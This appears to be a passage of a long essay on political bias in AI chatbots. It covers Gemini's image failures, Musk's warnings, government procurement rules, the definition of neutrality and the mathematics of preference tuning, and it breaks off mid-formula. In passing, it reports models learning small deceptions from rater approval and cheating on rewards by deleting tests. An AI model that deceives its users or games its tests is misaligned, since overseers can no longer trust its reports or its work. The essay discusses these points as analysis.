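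A less dramatic explanation is that Google was in a hurry. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, says in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* that the problem was solvable with a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably didn't have the resources to do it in the time available. Meta's image generator also drew Founding Fathers of various races, according to Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation*, so the mistake was easy to make. OpenAI had produced awkward pictures in 2022 and then largely fixed the problem by trial and error.

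Mowshowitz agreed the fault was easy to reduce. He suggested drawing what the user asked for, then having the text model estimate how often a given kind of person would appear in such a scene and adjusting the picture to match. He thought he and one engineer could build this in a day and get about 99% of cases right. That would be good enough for pictures of kings, but some dangers require at least 99.99%, which would be extremely hard to reach against users trying to break the system. He also thought haste was no excuse, because a safety technique has to work for the companies that actually use it, including careless ones under pressure from competitors.

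### Failing the designer and failing the public

A chatbot fails the company that designed it when it does something the company did not want. It fails its users or the public when it serves them badly, even if it does what the company wanted, as a chatbot built to favour one party would. If a company asks for neutrality and gets a slight lean that most of its customers share, the chatbot has failed the company, but few customers will object. A chatbot can also fail both the company and its users, as Gemini did with its pictures.

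Gemini's bias supports the argument from chatbots to dangerous agents only if Google didn't intend it. If Google did, the episode shows that it could steer its model. *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism*, a fiercely partisan essay from the New World, claims that Google intentionally trained Gemini to follow a far-left ideology. Platformer thought Google's statements pointed to a bug, not a policy. Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery considered another possible motive, fear of criticism, and called it the best case. An accident is the most likely explanation for the most notorious pictures, since multiracial Nazis pleased nobody and forced Google to withdraw a new product. The case for an accident is weaker for the written answers, because a mild lean might have looked normal to the staff who tested them, giving them no reason to correct it.

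If a company wants even-handed answers and its model takes on the raters' politics instead, the company has missed its target, even though the raters got the answers they liked. It hired the raters to stand in for its own aims, and their preferences were the kind of faulty substitute described in the argument. The raters' approval counts as success only if the company meant to adopt their politics.

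Much like Krueger, Mowshowitz warned readers who thought Google had done it all on purpose that knowing how to align a system won't save anyone if the people in charge choose badly. This is a serious worry, but it is no reason to expect those people to lose control of the system.

### Musk's claim that a "woke" AI would be deadly

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started its rival xAI, goes further than Alexander or Mowshowitz. In December 2022 he tweeted that the danger of training AI "to be woke—in other words, lie—is deadly", as TIME reported. Since then he has given two different explanations of how political training could kill people.

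One argument is that an AI could take a politically biased goal to an extreme. On Joe Rogan's podcast in October 2025, Musk imagined an AI whose developers had taught it that diversity matters most and that nothing is worse than misgendering someone. He said that if it became omnipotent, it might eliminate all humans so that nobody could misgender anyone. As evidence, he said that ChatGPT and Gemini had once rated misgendering Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman, as worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone (Smart, 2025, *Elon Musk Claims 'Straight, White Men' Could Be Executed By AI*).

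This extrapolation assumes that the political value outranks human life, that the system acts on it and doesn't just express it in conversation, and that nobody can stop the system. A chatbot's answer to a riddle is slight evidence for the first assumption and none for the others. Experiments on the values implied by models' choices are a better test. Musk's scenario is also not an alignment failure in the designer's sense, because the AI does exactly what it was trained to do, and the problem is that the developer chose a terrible goal.

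The riddle may support Alexander's view better than Musk's. Thalen, in *Elon Musk freaks over Google AI’s ‘woke’ refusal to misgender Caitlyn Jenner*, found that xAI's own chatbot, Grok, gave the same kind of answer as Gemini. Musk had promoted Grok as an alternative to left-leaning chatbots, so he presumably didn't want that answer. Changing the politics of Grok's instructions didn't give him reliable control either. Czopek (2025) reported that Grok posted antisemitic comments in July 2025 after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

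Musk's other explanation, which he gave in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is that a politically correct AI says things it doesn't believe or starts from contradictory principles, and that this could make it "go insane and do terrible things". His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL was ordered to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith and to keep them from learning what it was, so it decided to deliver them dead. Musk extrapolated from lying about one subject to a general breakdown, and his only support for this was a work of fiction.

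Musk offers truth-seeking as the remedy. In 2023 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it, according to Fortune (2023). Patel doubted this reasoning. He pointed out that Soviet and Nazi scientists had made real discoveries in physics, yet few people would have wanted them to become ever more powerful. Musk answered that truth-seeking only improved the odds. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz called Musk's ideas about alignment "confused at best".

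Mowshowitz shares part of the concern about dishonesty. He thought that Google, by secretly adding words to users' requests, was teaching Gemini a form of deception. But he didn't think removing the politics would solve this, because people reward small deceptions of every kind and a model trained on their approval will learn them. Patel made a similar point about training that involves no human approval. Developers spend most of their training effort on getting models to solve problems, and a model can earn its reward by cheating, for example by deleting the test its program was supposed to pass. Musk replied that reality is the best check, since a badly designed rocket explodes. Patel answered that a system could get the physics right and still deceive people about what it had done.

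## The view that political bias is a harm to society that safety work should cover

Some people think political bias in chatbots is a safety problem simply because it could harm society, even if no one loses control of an AI system and whatever the bias implies about future agents. Their argument starts with how many people now get information and advice from a few companies' models.

### Why scale matters

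The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week, up from 200 million a year before. Newspapers can also reach large audiences, but their readers usually know the paper's politics and can buy another if they dislike them. The worry about chatbots is that many users take them for neutral tools. Their answers are also private, so a rival editor doesn't see what a chatbot told somebody else.

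Suppose 10 million people ask a chatbot about rent control in the year before a referendum, and slightly slanted answers move one in 200 of them to vote the other way, all in the same direction. That is 50,000 votes. A consistent slant adds up over so many conversations, while errors that favoured each side equally often would mostly cancel out. The people affected wouldn't have much reason to complain, because each answer looked reasonable and the slant shows only across thousands of them. These numbers are invented, and the argument fails if slanted answers don't change people's minds. Researchers have tested in experiments whether they do.

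There is some evidence that people overlook this kind of bias. In an experiment summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 1,506 people spent five minutes writing about social media with suggestions from a biased AI system, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. The share who notice may be higher or lower with a chatbot people use every day.

The same report gives reasons to expect less influence in the real world than in the laboratory. Getting a message to people often costs more than producing it, and people who meet competing views are harder for any one source to sway. The first point applies to propagandists but not to a popular chatbot, which already has an audience. The second is a better reason to doubt that a slanted chatbot would have much influence, provided that people's other sources, including other chatbots, don't share its slant.

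An accidental slant in a chatbot would have the same effect on a referendum's result as a deliberate one, although it isn't manipulation in the usual sense because nobody intends it.

### Casper's reply to Christiano

Soon after Christiano published his essay, Casper wrote a reply urging safety researchers to take present-day problems much more seriously. His examples included self-driving cars, search engines, unemployment, AI weapons, and "bias/fairness/justice". He didn't list partisan bias separately, but it fits under "bias/fairness/justice".

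He gave three reasons. The first was that such harms matter in themselves, for the same reasons that health, poverty and animal welfare do. This is the moral premise of the scale argument, and it does not depend on any connection to human extinction.

Casper also expected the work to produce technical tools and laws that people could adapt for more dangerous systems. For example, to make recommender systems go well, engineers would have to separate what people truly want from what they seem to want. Preference tuning raises the same problem when a rater approves an answer because it flatters the rater's politics. To deal with discriminatory AI, governments would have to define harm and give victims a way to seek redress. Casper hoped the resulting bureaucracy would also hinder risky systems.

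Casper's third reason was that safety researchers needed allies. He thought they should not fight the people who work on present-day harms, because the two groups had too many adversaries in common. Sympathetic outsiders had recently told him that they felt dismissed. He called it "empirically, overwhelmingly clear" that this neglect was a bigger cause of backlash than inoffensive chatbots were, but he offered little evidence beyond those conversations.

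A reader of Casper's post advised the opposite. The reader thought that the people building AI saw many near-term researchers as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", so anyone who wanted to influence the builders should keep their distance from those researchers. Political bias makes this advice harder to apply, because work on it could win allies on one side of politics and lose them on the other.

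Christiano agreed with most of Casper's reply. He thought some near-term uses of alignment research could be top priorities for people trying to do good, and he wanted to help those who worked on them. But he worried about misleading people. He was then working on ways to detect when an AI system is behaving abnormally. Someone who thought the purpose was to prevent car crashes would judge his research by the wrong standard, and might support it for reasons he considered "kind of dishonest".

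Casper found it hard to imagine a tool that could find hidden misalignment but no other faults, since any misaligned model does bad things on some set of inputs. Another participant suggested a method for checking whether a model's answers accurately reflect its knowledge. This would do little for a self-driving car, which crashes because it can't drive well enough, not because it is hiding its ability. Political bias may suit Casper's argument better than cars do, because a model that could write equally good speeches for both sides but doesn't is failing to use an ability it has. That is closer to the failures that concern Christiano.

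The two men disagreed more about whether work on bias belonged in the same field as Christiano's research than about whether anyone should do it. A government could accept Casper's first reason and still assign the work to a different team, as British ministers said they had done.

### Support from the left and the right

Researchers who study algorithmic fairness began studying political bias by asking whose views AI systems represent. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has a chapter on their work and defines bias as systematic errors that favour certain groups or worldviews. Developers train models mostly on English text from Western countries, which leaves out oral traditions and cultures with little digitised writing. In the chapter's example, a model for expectant mothers in rural Malawi fails because its developers used data from mothers in urban Canada.

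The chapter treats political opinion as another case of the same problem. Different systems favour different ideologies, and a single system's political leaning can change with the topic or the language. In one study, a model gave more conservative answers in languages associated with conservative societies. The chapter lists possible causes, including training data, companies' content filters and feedback from biased human evaluators, which affects models through preference tuning. On this view, the 40 or so contractors who judged InstructGPT's answers represented the world's population poorly, whichever way they leaned. Fairness researchers tend to recommend involving more kinds of people, although the chapter warns that participation may not resolve their conflicts.

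American conservatives have a similar complaint about a different group. President Trump set it out in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025). He wrote that Americans will use AI to learn, get information and manage their daily lives, and that ideology built into the models can distort their output. He singled out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as "an existential threat to reliable AI". Without naming any company, he cited pictures like Gemini's, the riddle about misgendering and nuclear war, and a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races.

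Both groups object to a company building the worldview of its staff or raters into a system that everyone uses. They agree that the Gemini pictures were a mistake, as does the 2025 report. They disagree about more ordinary cases. Image generators tend to draw pilots as men and hairdressers as women, which fairness researchers call bias. A developer who corrects it may be doing what Trump calls "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". His definition of DEI also includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many fairness researchers use to explain how the bias arose.

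### The international report and the European code

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no chapter on bias. According to a footnote, its scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, wrote that the team had decided after wide consultation to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. He wanted the report to complement the work of a new United Nations scientific panel. The team therefore left bias to others without concluding that it was harmless.

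The European Union's AI Act gives more support to the social view. Its recitals list foreseeable harm to democratic processes among the systemic risks that the most powerful models might pose. But the Act's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, does not list political bias as a separate risk.

According to the European Commission, the code's chapter on safety and security concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be between five and 15. The text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

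- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

The code describes the last of these as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", and the word "strategic" seems to exclude a slant that nobody planned. The code mentions "discriminatory bias" only as a tendency that might lead to a systemic risk.

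Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to non-discrimination, freedom of expression and democratic processes. A company could decide that its chatbot's political bias endangers elections and add that risk to its list. It could also justify leaving it out, because the code counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A political bias reaches more people as a model becomes popular, but it doesn't obviously depend on how capable the model is.

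In a joint letter about the code's third draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) and other civil-society groups had already objected that the drafters had made it optional to consider risks to fundamental rights. They pointed out that the international report recognised such risks. The final code is somewhat firmer, since companies must draw on its examples when they compile their lists of risks, but each company still chooses what to include. The groups' appeal to the international report is also weaker now that its second edition leaves out bias.

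### The American rules for federal purchases

The United States has written the conservative version of this view into rules, but only for AI that the federal government buys. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. His order lets agencies buy only language models that meet two principles.

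Trump sets out two principles for models, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the first, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under the second, it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", the only dogma he names. Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

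The order in the Federal Register allows companies to meet the second principle largely through disclosure. They can show the government a model's system prompt, specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding the weights where possible. A company that breaches its contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time may lose the contract and have to pay for taking the model out of service.

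Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the order in a December 2025 memorandum known as M-26-04, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask every company selling a language model for some basic material:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model card or similar document, which typically outlines the model's training, risks and test scores
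- guides for users
- a way for users to report output that violates the principles.

An agency that needs greater assurance, for example because the public will use the model, may ask the company to disclose more. This can include the system prompt, the content filters, any changes the company made to satisfy a foreign government, and the company's own tests for bias, such as matched pairs of prompts on political topics. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report violations. Vought told them to make compliance a material term of each contract, so that they can end the contract if a company refuses to correct a breach. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

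The memorandum was milder in tone than Trump's July order. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* compared it to the government's normal treatment of high-risk contracts, and noted that the word "woke" appeared in it only in the title of Trump's order. Vought also restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", although David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said that DEI was the order's main target. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* called the guidance "relatively limited". The guidance bans no particular model and exempts national security systems and models that agencies get under free open-source licences.

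Individual departments then wrote their own rules. In May 2026 the Energy Department issued a contract clause with guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The Pentagon followed in October. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the Pentagon's contracting chief, John Tenaglia, told purchasing officials that compliance was mandatory but gave them templates they could adapt to each contract. The templates help officials choose how much disclosure to require, list the documents companies need to submit, and supply wording for the contract.

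The Pentagon had already begun to buy AI partly on political grounds. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, criticised the department's January 2026 AI strategy for making "model objectivity" a primary purchasing criterion without defining the term. The October guidance advises officials to define key terms in their contracts, so each contract could set a different standard.

### Whether the rules cover an accidental lean

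The ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments in Trump's order does not cover a lean that preference tuning produces by accident. A company could tell its raters to be neutral, write a neutral system prompt, and still end up with a model that leans left. It could hand over every document that the government wants and, on a narrow reading of the order, comply. The more general requirement that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" might still apply, but a company can't disclose a judgment that it doesn't know its model has learned.

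Neither Trump's order nor Vought's memorandum explains whether a political lean becomes intentional once the company knows about it and sells the model anyway. The order permits an openly partisan model, as long as the user can easily see the ideological judgments behind it. That permission makes sense if the main danger is a company secretly pushing its politics, but it fits poorly with the scale argument, which is about the effect on readers.

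The Department of Energy goes further with a clause under which a contractor's system may not, by default, "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint," whether or not anyone intended it to. The contractor must test for bias, with matched prompts where feasible, correct any serious bias at its own expense, and recheck the system every year. The department can withhold payment if the contractor doesn't correct a breach in time.

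This clause is the closest American equivalent to treating a political lean as a defect in itself, but it covers only part of the department's AI. It does not yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories. Contractors may also struggle to comply fully, because they must provide accurate answers without disadvantaging any viewpoint, and an accurate answer about whether vaccines cause autism disadvantages the view that they do.

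### Who does the testing, and who defines neutrality

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, supports the aim of unbiased AI in government but doubts that these rules will achieve it. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that the companies test their own products. They can tune a model to do well on a familiar test without fixing its faults elsewhere. Vought also set no minimum level of detail for model cards. According to Hickok, xAI released Grok 4 without one, later published a card that acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about reducing it, and then omitted the word "bias" from the card for Grok 4.1.

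Hickok also criticises Vought for telling agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", because most of the leading developers already had contracts. She wants independent evaluators and a public system for complaints, which now usually go to the company. The Energy Department's clause partly meets her request for independent evaluators, because the government must approve the tests that contractors use, but the contractors still run the tests and report the results.

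Her most serious charge is that the administration enforces neutrality selectively. A coalition she belongs to warned the budget office that Grok broke the government's own rules, citing responses that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and appeared to question the number of people killed in the Holocaust. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the penalties for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Yet agencies kept using Grok, and the Pentagon offered it on a platform open to more than three million staff. Hickok campaigns on this issue, and Grok is only one product, but it is an obvious test of whether the rules apply to all political directions.

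This leads to a free speech objection, because a government that decides what counts as neutral can use the definition to promote its own politics, and companies that want its business have a reason to go along. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's summary of Trump's order, overstates what the order does by describing it as prohibiting AI models that promote or incorporate concepts such as DEI and systemic racism. Private companies may still build such models and sell them to the public, and the list of concepts comes from Trump's statement of purpose, not from the two principles that bind agencies. But a company deciding how its chatbot should discuss racism will probably read the statement of purpose as well as the principles.

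Defenders can reply that the government is acting as a customer, not a censor. It expects civil servants to serve the public without favouring a party, and it can reasonably expect the same of software it pays for. This is a good answer if companies build separate versions for the government, but then the rules do nothing about the slant that hundreds of millions of ordinary users might encounter. If companies sell everyone the same model, the rules could reduce that slant or replace it with one that the administration prefers. Hickok points out that the public cannot see what "government versions" the companies may have supplied or how they performed in tests, so outsiders have little way of knowing which is happening.

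## The view that no neutral chatbot exists to compare with

People who hold the fourth view doubt that anyone can say what a neutral answer is, although government rules on neutral AI assume that somebody can. They argue that calling a chatbot biased requires a neutral point to measure from, and that picking one is already a political choice. A result that puts ChatGPT left of centre may therefore depend as much on where the testers put the centre as on ChatGPT.

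### Why neutrality may be impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why no chatbot can achieve it. A moderate view halfway between left and right is still a political position. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully check whether a chatbot is neutral, because the consequences of its answers are uncertain and its developer's intentions are hidden.

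They add that the training text and the raters have biases of their own, and that a model's output is partly random, so even a model that was neutral on average would sometimes give a slanted answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* likewise concludes that the way developers train these models makes it impossible to remove political bias entirely.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) argues that two simpler definitions of neutrality also fail. The first is stating only facts, but a chatbot can mislead people by stating some facts and leaving out others. The second is having no effect on anyone's opinions, but a chatbot trained to do that would have to hide good arguments from users, or even lie to them, whenever the truth might change their minds.

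The argument from values shows that no answer is free of political assumptions, but not that all answers are equally partisan. An answer that presupposes the value of tolerance favours that value, yet most people in both main American parties could accept it. Fisher and colleagues largely agree. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and want developers to approximate it.

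### One question and four neutral points

Suppose an American asks a chatbot whether Congress should raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $15. It replies: "Yes. Most low-paid workers would earn more and fewer families would be poor, although some workers would lose their jobs." Whether this answer is biased depends on which answer counts as neutral.

One candidate for a neutral answer is the midpoint between the two parties' positions. Democrats in Congress proposed a $17 federal minimum wage in 2023, while Republicans have shown "yearslong opposition" to any federal increase, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley sponsors bill to raise federal minimum wage to $15* (2025). Halfway between the current $7.25 and $17 is about $12, so the chatbot's answer leans left by this standard.

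The same answer looks mainstream when compared with public opinion. Pew Research Center's *Across most demographic groups, majorities favor raising federal minimum wage to $15* found 62% support, so a chatbot that declined to take sides would be to the right of the public. But support differed by party in the Program for Public Consultation's *Two-Thirds of Voters Favor a $15 Federal Minimum Wage*, a University of Maryland survey. Fewer than half of Republicans supported $15, although majorities in both parties accepted $12. Someone who thinks neutrality requires agreement across parties would choose $12.

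A third possibility is to follow the balance of expert evidence. *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, from the Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that advises Congress, supports the chatbot's second sentence. The agency expects an increase to raise most low-wage workers' earnings and generally reduce poverty, but also to put some people out of work. It considers the size of these effects very uncertain, because many studies find little or no effect on employment and many others find substantial losses. Fortune (2021) reported the agency's estimate that a $15 minimum by 2025 would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. This evidence doesn't support the chatbot's "yes", because economists can't say whether that is a good trade without deciding how much each outcome matters.

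The last candidate is equal treatment of both sides' requests. Testing for it requires comparing at least two answers, such as a speech in favour of $15 and a speech against it. Phan and colleagues, who use this standard, point out that a person who hates cats isn't necessarily biased against them if they dislike all animals equally. A chatbot that said "yes" to $15 could therefore still pass if it served opponents of the increase equally well. Testers don't need to locate the political centre, but they still have to decide which requests match. Phan and colleagues pair Obama with Reagan and socialism with capitalism. Someone who thinks socialism has a far worse record would consider equal criticism of the two slanted.

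### How the midpoint moves

The midpoint between parties moves whenever a party changes its position. In 2021 leading Democrats wanted a federal minimum wage of $15, and two years later they wanted $17. A chatbot that recommended $15 throughout would have agreed with them at first and later recommended less than they wanted. In June 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Peter Welch introduced a bill for $15 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Welch Introduce Legislation to Increase Federal Minimum Wage to $15*, 2025). If the rest of Hawley's party adopted his figure and the Democrats stayed at $17, the midpoint would be $16 and the chatbot would be to the right of it.

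Public opinion can stay far from the parties' midpoint for decades. An older Gallup poll found that 74% of Republicans wanted Congress to raise the minimum wage by some amount, and that overall support had stayed above 75% for two decades. Congress has never linked the minimum wage to prices, so inflation reduces its value every year, and a chatbot that favours no change in effect favours a slow cut. This illustrates Fisher and colleagues' point about inaction.

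The centre also differs between countries. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study from before Sweden's 2026 election. The researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish political issues, such as whether to cut taxes or nationalise schools. They classified about 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral, then compared them with the parties' positions. Most models came out near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception, differing sharply on migration, crime and gender.

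American studies often place models from the same companies left of centre. Their results may differ from the Swedish study's partly because Sweden's centre is further left than America's, but the studies also used different questions and methods. A model that mostly writes balanced texts, as GPT did in the Swedish study, may also score near the centre in any country.

### When accuracy looks partisan

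If the parties disagree about facts, an accurate chatbot will sometimes agree with one of them. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model that reports the expert consensus on climate change, vaccines and tariffs can end up with positions that Americans associate with Democrats. Most Republicans also used to cite the evidence against tariffs, until their party changed its position even though the evidence had not changed. The author thinks Democrats greatly exaggerate how often the facts support them, but also cites an experiment in which training reward models only for truthfulness gave them a modest left-wing lean.

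*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further, treating the lean as a by-product of alignment itself. If a lean comes from accuracy, correcting it would mean replacing true answers with false ones.

An accurate chatbot can still favour one side, because it has to choose which facts to mention. In December 2023, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published its estimates for a $17 minimum wage. *Raise the Wage Act Will Lift 400,000 People Out of Poverty* (2023), from the Committee on Education and the Workforce Democrats, also announced raises for up to 19 million workers. Republican senator Bill Cassidy's statement, on the Senate HELP Committee's *CBO* page, put the loss of up to 1.4 million jobs in its headline. A chatbot could repeat either party's numbers and cite the CBO as the source.

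The defence works even less well when a question is about values. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked American voters two questions about the minimum wage. The first was whether an increase reduces jobs, which evidence can in principle answer. Among those who talk about politics nearly every day, 52% said it does. The second was whether it was more important to raise the minimum wage or to have more entry-level jobs, which no study of employment could settle. Voters split 44% to 43%, with 56% of Democrats but only 33% of Republicans choosing the wage increase.

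There is evidence of a political lean on questions like this, and it needs another explanation. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, chose 20 American disputes that turn mainly on values, including abortion, the death penalty and the $15 minimum wage. They had 7,434 people rate chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Liberals rated the ordinary answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama higher than conservatives did. GPT's answers averaged 0.72 among liberals and 0.60 among conservatives, on a scale where 1 is strong approval, while Grok's averages were almost equal.

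When the researchers told GPT to give each side a short paragraph, approval was 0.69 among liberals and 0.68 among conservatives, so most of the gap must come from the ordinary answers rather than from conservatives trusting AI less. Facts could still account for some of the gap, since an answer about a carbon tax will probably mention the climate. Stray and colleagues also warn that facts and values are hard to separate, because people disagree about which sources to trust and sometimes change their values when they learn what a policy does. Even so, getting the facts right can't justify a chatbot's preference on the death penalty.

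### Approximations and their costs

Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate neutrality. The first four in the table apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the chatbots on the market.

| Approximation | What happens with the minimum wage question | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
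| Avoidance | It states the current wage and stops there | A bare fact can seem to endorse the status quo |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | The answer may still influence the reader |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives every user the same kind of answer | It can't adapt to what a user wants |
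| Reflective neutrality | It matches the user's own politics | It may reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among chatbots with different politics | Most current models lean the same way |

Some of these are incompatible. A chatbot can't treat all users alike and also reflect each user's politics, so a developer has to choose between them.

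The developer must also decide which questions call for neutrality. Fisher and colleagues thought a chatbot should directly answer questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and they tested several older models with such questions. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers, as it might for an ordinary political dispute. The researchers admit that their choice of the right response was subjective.

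### Imperfect impartiality in other institutions

Testers can measure differences in treatment without locating the political centre, and large differences are a fault even without a perfect standard of neutrality. Phan and colleagues had an AI judge compare the rhetoric in matched answers from seven leading models. The most even-handed, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% for consistency, and GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%. The figures depend on what the judge counts as slanted, but the difficulty of defining neutrality is unlikely to explain scores this low.

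Other institutions manage with imperfect norms of neutrality. Judges have political opinions, but courts keep them off cases in which they have a personal stake, and the losing side can often appeal. British broadcasters must treat political controversies with "due impartiality", which doesn't require equal time for every view. Wikipedia asks its editors to describe each main side of a dispute in a way that side would recognise as fair. Stray adds the example of professional mediators, who try to support every party equally without pretending that all are right.

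These institutions also let people challenge a decision in ways that chatbots mostly don't. Wikipedia's readers can see who changed an article and argue about it in public, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. Wikipedia's editors can take weeks to decide whether a view is too marginal to include, while a chatbot has to answer within seconds on any subject.

Borrowing an institution's definition of neutrality can also favour that institution. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used AI judges to compare Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Musk's company. It based its definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's because Grokipedia offered no alternative. To check whether this gave Wikipedia an unfair advantage, the study repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles without giving the judges a definition.

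Stray's proposal turns Wikipedia's norm into a measurement called maximum equal approval. Researchers show possible answers to people on both sides of an issue and record each side's average approval, *s*₁ and *s*₂. They discard any answer if another one raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. In the study with Yang, this method chose the answer with a paragraph for each side on 60% of the issues. People approved only slightly more of answers that argued purely for their own side, at about 0.75.

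The method works less well when people object to hearing the other side at all. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. A participant who read a balanced answer on school vouchers complained, "There are not two sides of this coin". Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest including any position that enough people hold, however weak its arguments. This protects minorities from being ignored, but it could put a popular falsehood in the answer. The researchers expect people on the other side to give low ratings to misleading claims, though they haven't yet tested this on factual disputes.

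### Who chooses the target

If neutrality involves political choices, it matters who makes them, and at present it is mostly the companies. OpenAI wrote its own definition of bias, chose the questions and tested its own models. Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* notes that Anthropic has also published a favourable study of its own models and that Musk has promised a "politically neutral" Grok, while the White House has its own idea of what neutral means. They could all sincerely want neutrality and still disagree about how a chatbot should behave.

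Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's leanings on several dimensions and describe its training data and the people who rated its answers. Different countries and languages would have separate labels. They don't settle whether governments, companies or users should decide what the labels include. They also warn that the First Amendment may prevent the American government from dictating what a private company's chatbot says. Maximum equal approval would give the public more influence, although researchers would still choose the issues and write the survey.

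This view also weakens the argument that political bias is an alignment failure, because a developer can't clearly miss a target that nobody has defined, and "be neutral" is too vague to count as a definition. A company could adopt a more specific target, such as "write equally strong speeches for both sides of these 200 questions." If its chatbot fell short, the company would have an alignment problem even if critics thought the target was wrong. This is compatible with Christiano's separation of alignment from the choice of goals.

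## How preference tuning can move a model's politics

Preference tuning can give a chatbot a political lean that nobody asked for. If raters, on average, like one kind of answer slightly more than another, the mathematics of tuning can make the chatbot give that kind of answer almost every time, even if no one mentions politics.

### From choices to scores

Raters choose between answers, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer. Developers usually get from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. Let *a* and *b* be two answers to the same prompt, and let *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) be their rewards, the scores that the reward model gives them. The chance that a rater prefers *a* is then

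*P*(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

where exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Mathematicians call this the logistic function of the reward gap, *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*). A gap of zero gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing.

The developer trains the reward model by adjusting its weights until these chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If a share *p* of raters prefers *a*, the best-fitting gap is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

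### From scores to a tuned chatbot

For any prompt, a language model gives each possible answer *y* a probability, π(*y*). Tuning starts from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the version that has already learned from the answers contractors wrote. Training then looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − β × *D*(π, π_ref)

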